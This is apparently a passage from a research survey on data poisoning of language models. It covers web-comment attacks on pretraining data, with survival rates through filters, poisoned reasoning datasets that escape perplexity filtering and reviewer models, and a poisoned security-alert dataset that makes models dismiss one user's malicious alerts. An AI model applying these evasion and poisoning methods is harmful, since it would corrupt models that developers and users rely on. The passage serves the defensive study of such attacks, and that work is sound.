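Writing 250 poisoned documents is easy, but the attacker also has to get them into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites without knowing which pages a developer will use. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted the comments into stored copies of web pages and ran the altered copies through the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset.

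About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the comments inserted there, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. An attempt on a random page therefore has a 0.13% chance of success, so 250 successes would take about 190,000 attempts. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would have to post about 6,300 comments, if the sites' spam protection let them through.

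These comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, far less text than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Rewriting the web text with a language model, as some developers do before training, eliminated the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the false claims. Attacks through adverts failed because the text extracted from the page didn't include the adverts.

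Graf and colleagues measured the effect on models by adding comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.1% of the data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning, the gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept a larger gap of 7.4 points.

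By contrast, in Hu and colleagues' main experiment the largest model kept the most. The studies used different behaviours, poisons and measures of success, so they don't settle whether larger models are harder to clean.

### Poisoned datasets for fine-tuning

An attacker can avoid these filters by publishing a dataset for others to download. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied collections of worked solutions, which developers use to train models to reason step by step. The most popular collection they list has about 76,000 downloads a month. Their attacker changes only the reasoning in some solutions and leaves the questions and final answers correct, as in clean-label poisoning.

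The altered reasoning can affect subjects that the dataset doesn't cover. For example, poisoned chemistry solutions can lead a model to recommend a particular product when someone asks about online privacy. The attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, while the models' scores on standard reasoning tests improved by 10% to 15%, so a user who checked only those scores would have a reason to keep the dataset. Filtering by perplexity didn't find the poisons, and language models that reviewed the reasoning caught them only by rejecting many clean examples too.

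A small specialised dataset gives its supplier even more control. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two models to sort security alerts. They used a dataset of 1,100 alerts, in which they had labelled 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice as harmless. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. The poisoning accounts for only part of this result, because models trained on clean data dismissed 20% and 71% of her alerts.

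### The attacker's budget

A threat model for these attacks has to give the budget as a number of documents and their length, instead of a distance in pixel values, and specify which sources the attacker can write to. Anyone can try to post a comment or edit Wikipedia, but buying an expired domain costs some money, and a poisoned fine-tuning set works only if a developer chooses to use it. Removing comments before training, as Graf and colleagues suggest, reduces the commenter's budget to zero but doesn't stop someone who has bought an expired domain.
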